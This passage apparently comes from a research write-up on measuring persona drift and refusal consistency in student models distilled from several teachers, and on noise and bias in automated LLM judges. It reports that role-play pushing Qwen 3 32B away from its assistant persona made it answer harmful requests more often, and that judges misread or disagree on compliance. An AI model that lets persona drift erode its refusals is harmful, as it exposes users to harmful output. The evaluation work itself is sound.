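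Other models then posed as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed within the assistant's usual range during coding and writing help, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the latest user message predicted a model's position on the axis well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only weakly predicted the change since its last response (R² of 0.10). So a model's position depends more on what the user just said than on the number of turns.

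Drift can affect refusals. In a separate test with Qwen 3 32B, the further a role moved the model from the assistant's end of the axis in one turn, the more often the model answered a harmful request in the next, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance was not the only factor, since the model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, though both roles were about equally far from the assistant.

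The axis shows whether a student is still acting as an assistant, but not which teacher it resembles. Teachers A and B would probably both sit near the same end, so a student could switch between them without moving along it. The axis is more useful for deciding whether a change late in a conversation is ordinary drift. A researcher would give both the pooled and single-teacher students the disputed requests again after several turns of coding help and after several turns of emotional conversation. If only the pooled student changes its refusals, and its position on the axis does not explain the change, the conversation may have led it to behave like a different teacher.

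Self-description is not a reliable measure of drift. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played assigned characters through long conversations. Their self-descriptions barely changed between the sixth and eighteenth turns, while observers rated the strongly marked characters as fading.

### Errors by automated judges

The full test produces more than half a million responses, so other models have to score nearly all of them, and their errors can look like instability in the student. If a judge mislabels 5 per cent of responses at random and each request is sampled eight times, a third of the requests that a student always answers the same way will still get at least one wrong label. The variance between requests is less affected. For the student that always refuses half the requests and never refuses the rest, it falls from 0.25 to about 0.21.

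Judge noise affected Larsen's results. With random sampling off, Qwen 2.5 7B received inconsistent labels on 81 requests, and judge noise alone explained at least nine of them. Llama-3.1-8B seemed inconsistent on 32 per cent of requests with a Llama judge and 27.3 per cent with a Claude judge. A researcher could estimate this noise by scoring a sample of identical responses several times, then subtract it.

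Judges disagree more when the criteria leave room for interpretation. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet rated 48.1 per cent of them non-compliant, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and OpenAI's o3 35.5 per cent. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A value score from one judge therefore depends partly on how that judge interprets the rules.

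The risk is greater when the judge comes from the same family as a teacher. A Claude judge may score another teacher's refusals as partial answers because they differ from Claude's way of declining. Larsen used a judge from outside the tested families because of this concern but did not measure the bias. Schaffelder and Gatt found that Llama preferred summaries by Llama, which suggests the concern is reasonable. The safest choice is to use two judges from companies that supplied neither teacher and to have people label a few hundred responses.

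Those labels should cover each category and language separately, because high overall agreement can hide the errors that matter most here. Partial answers made up 10.9 per cent of the Llama responses in Larsen's detailed analysis. A judge that mislabelled them all and got everything else right would still be correct 89 per cent of the time, but it could never detect a blended persona.
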